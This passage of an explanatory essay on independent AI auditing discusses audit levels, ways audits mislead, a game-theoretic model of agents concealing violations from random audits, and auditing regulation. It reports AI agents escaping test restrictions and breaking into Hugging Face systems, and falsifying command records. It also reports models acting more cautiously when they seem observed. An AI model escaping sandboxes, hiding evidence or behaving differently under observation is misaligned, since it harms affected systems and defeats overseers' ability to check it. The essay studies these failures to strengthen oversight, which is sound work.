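Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and a level 2 audit a million or more. The top two levels, 3 and 4, could cost several million a year. In January 2026 they thought no existing audits went beyond level 1. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI, and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if large investments began soon.

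Public reports up to early December 2026 don't seem to include a pilot of either level, though a company could have run one privately. In one investigation, by the non-profit METR, some of the access was nearly as deep as level 3. METR investigated a July incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests escaped their restrictions and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for people to read, so METR used AI, spent about 400,000 dollars on computation, and still had doubts about whether the AI's readings were accurate. METR also knew what it was investigating, whereas a level 3 auditor would first have to notice such an incident.

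The lender bought its model, so it might show the applicant an audit of the model's developer. A level 1 audit that found the model had no serious ability to help with cyberattacks would add nothing to the assurance case above. A level 3 audit could support the last row, because its auditors would see the training data and cryptographic records of the training.

### The audited system and the one in use

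An audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead people about the one that decides their cases. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem *portfolio blindness*. The lender might run one agent for online applicants and a cheaper one for applications from car dealers, and submit only the first for audit. Another version is *configuration drift*, where the model's weights stay the same but another part of the system changes. If the lender connects its agent to a second credit bureau with older records two months after the audit, the error rate the auditor measured no longer applies.

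Proofs of inference, or the statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues suggest for level 2, can show that the audited model is the one in use, but not that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which gave leading models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

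Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor of the loan agent could partly achieve both aims, avoiding detection and finding problems early, by submitting invented applications through the public website. The auditor would choose the cases, and the agent would receive them among real ones. The invented applicants would need convincing bureau records, though, or the agent might be able to tell them apart from real people.

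The company can also game the audit without changing the system. If it decides which period a report covers, whom it includes and what counts as an error, it can publish a figure that is accurate but useless. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 200,000 refusals were wrong, but only 100 of the applicants wrongly refused appealed and won. If the lender counts only successful appeals as errors, it can report an error rate of 0.05% instead of 1%.

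An organization could also hire several auditors and publish only the opinion it likes. If each auditor independently has a 30% chance of missing a fault, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will miss it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this.

### More audits, better hiding

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why auditing more often may be only a partial remedy. In the model, a provider audits its AI agent at random. The agent can obey or break the rules, and if it breaks them, it can spend effort on hiding the evidence.

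In a simplified version, an agent that would gain g from a violation commits it if

g > k + a · q · S

Here k is the cost of concealment, a the probability of an audit, q the probability that an audit finds the violation, and S the penalty. The agent chooses the degree of concealment that minimizes the right-hand side. Suppose the penalty is 100, and concealment costs 8 and reduces q from 0.9 to 0.2.

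| Audit probability | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a concealed one | Agent that would gain 10 | Agent that would gain 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9 | Violates openly | Violates openly |
| 20% | 18 | 12 | Obeys | Violates and conceals it |

Quadrupling the audits deters the first agent. The second agent continues but now hides what it does, so its chance of being caught falls from 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9) to 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

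A larger penalty can solve this. With S at 4,000, even the 5% audit rate deters both agents, since a concealed violation then costs 48. But if the agents can destroy all the evidence for the same cost of 8, q is zero, and both will violate the rules no matter how frequent the audits are or how large the penalty is. Durable evidence therefore matters more than the number of audits. If evidence can't be made durable, Gans and Holden suggest making concealment harder or making violations less attractive, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping.

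These theoretical results depend on their assumptions. The agent has to understand the odds and respond to the penalty, and the provider has to be able to set the penalty as high as it likes. Gans and Holden think the provider can do this because it writes the agent's training objective, but they add that specifying a penalty may not change what an agent prefers. The agent also must not be able to find out in advance whether an audit is coming. If it can find out by spending resources, rare audits with huge penalties are the most vulnerable, because the agent gains most from knowing when they will happen.

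Gans and Holden use the Hugging Face incident as their main illustration. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some developed ways to make the record of their commands show things they had not done. OpenAI's grader did not perform that check, and the evidence of the main violation survived. On their account, the failure was that the agents stood to lose only the credit for the task, and that the grader was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. The incident fits their model but is not an independent test of it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), another theoretical paper, also finds that penalties can favour concealment, and recommends checking with a monitor that the developer has never used in training.

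Gans and Holden believe their mechanisms apply to people too. One important difference between a company and an AI agent is that nobody can raise a company's fines without limit. An auditor of the lender would therefore depend even more on evidence the lender can't destroy, such as log roots held by a witness, and on choosing dates and files the lender can't predict.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the client if they report bad news. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues from financial auditing that reputation keeps auditors honest. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had signed off on the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen already had a reputation to protect when it signed off, so the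 example also shows that reputation isn't enough.

After Enron and other scandals, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving in either direction between an auditor and a company it has audited. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent organisation to handle accreditation and funding, because AI safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

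Working inside a company can threaten auditors' independence, as money can. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Those at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that such auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Anthropic could also redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, though not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Outside readers couldn't tell whether a passage had been removed for a permitted reason, so someone independent would need to see the full text.

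### What the rules require

In the United States, most commitments to outside audits are still voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. A first violation of the law can cost up to a million dollars and later ones up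 to three million, which is small for a company of that size. The auditors check whether the developer complies with the law, mainly with its duties to plan for and report on catastrophic risks, and they are not required to check individual decisions such as those on loans.

The Transparency Coalition reports that California will keep a register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

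The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk system goes on the market. For some systems, a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the documents and tests the system. But for systems that assess creditworthiness, Article 43 requires the provider to do the assessment itself. These duties begin in December 2027, and even then the Act won't require an outsider to audit the loan agent before the lender uses it.

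Banks have had a related practice for much longer, called *model risk management*. The current US version is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. Its central idea is *effective challenge*, a critical review by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. They examine a model's design, compare its outputs with what really happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier withholds the code or data. The reviewers may be the bank's own employees, so effective challenge doesn't have to be an outside audit.

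The guidance is not binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out the loan agent. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Simple fixed rules are excluded too. If the lender were a large US bank, the guidance would apply to a statistical scoring model, but not to a published debt rule or to an agent that reads bank statements and writes refusals. Leaving out the rule makes sense because anyone can check it by hand, but the agent is the hardest of the three to check. The guidance leaves banks to work out suitable controls for excluded tools under their own risk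 management.

This gap may not last. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.
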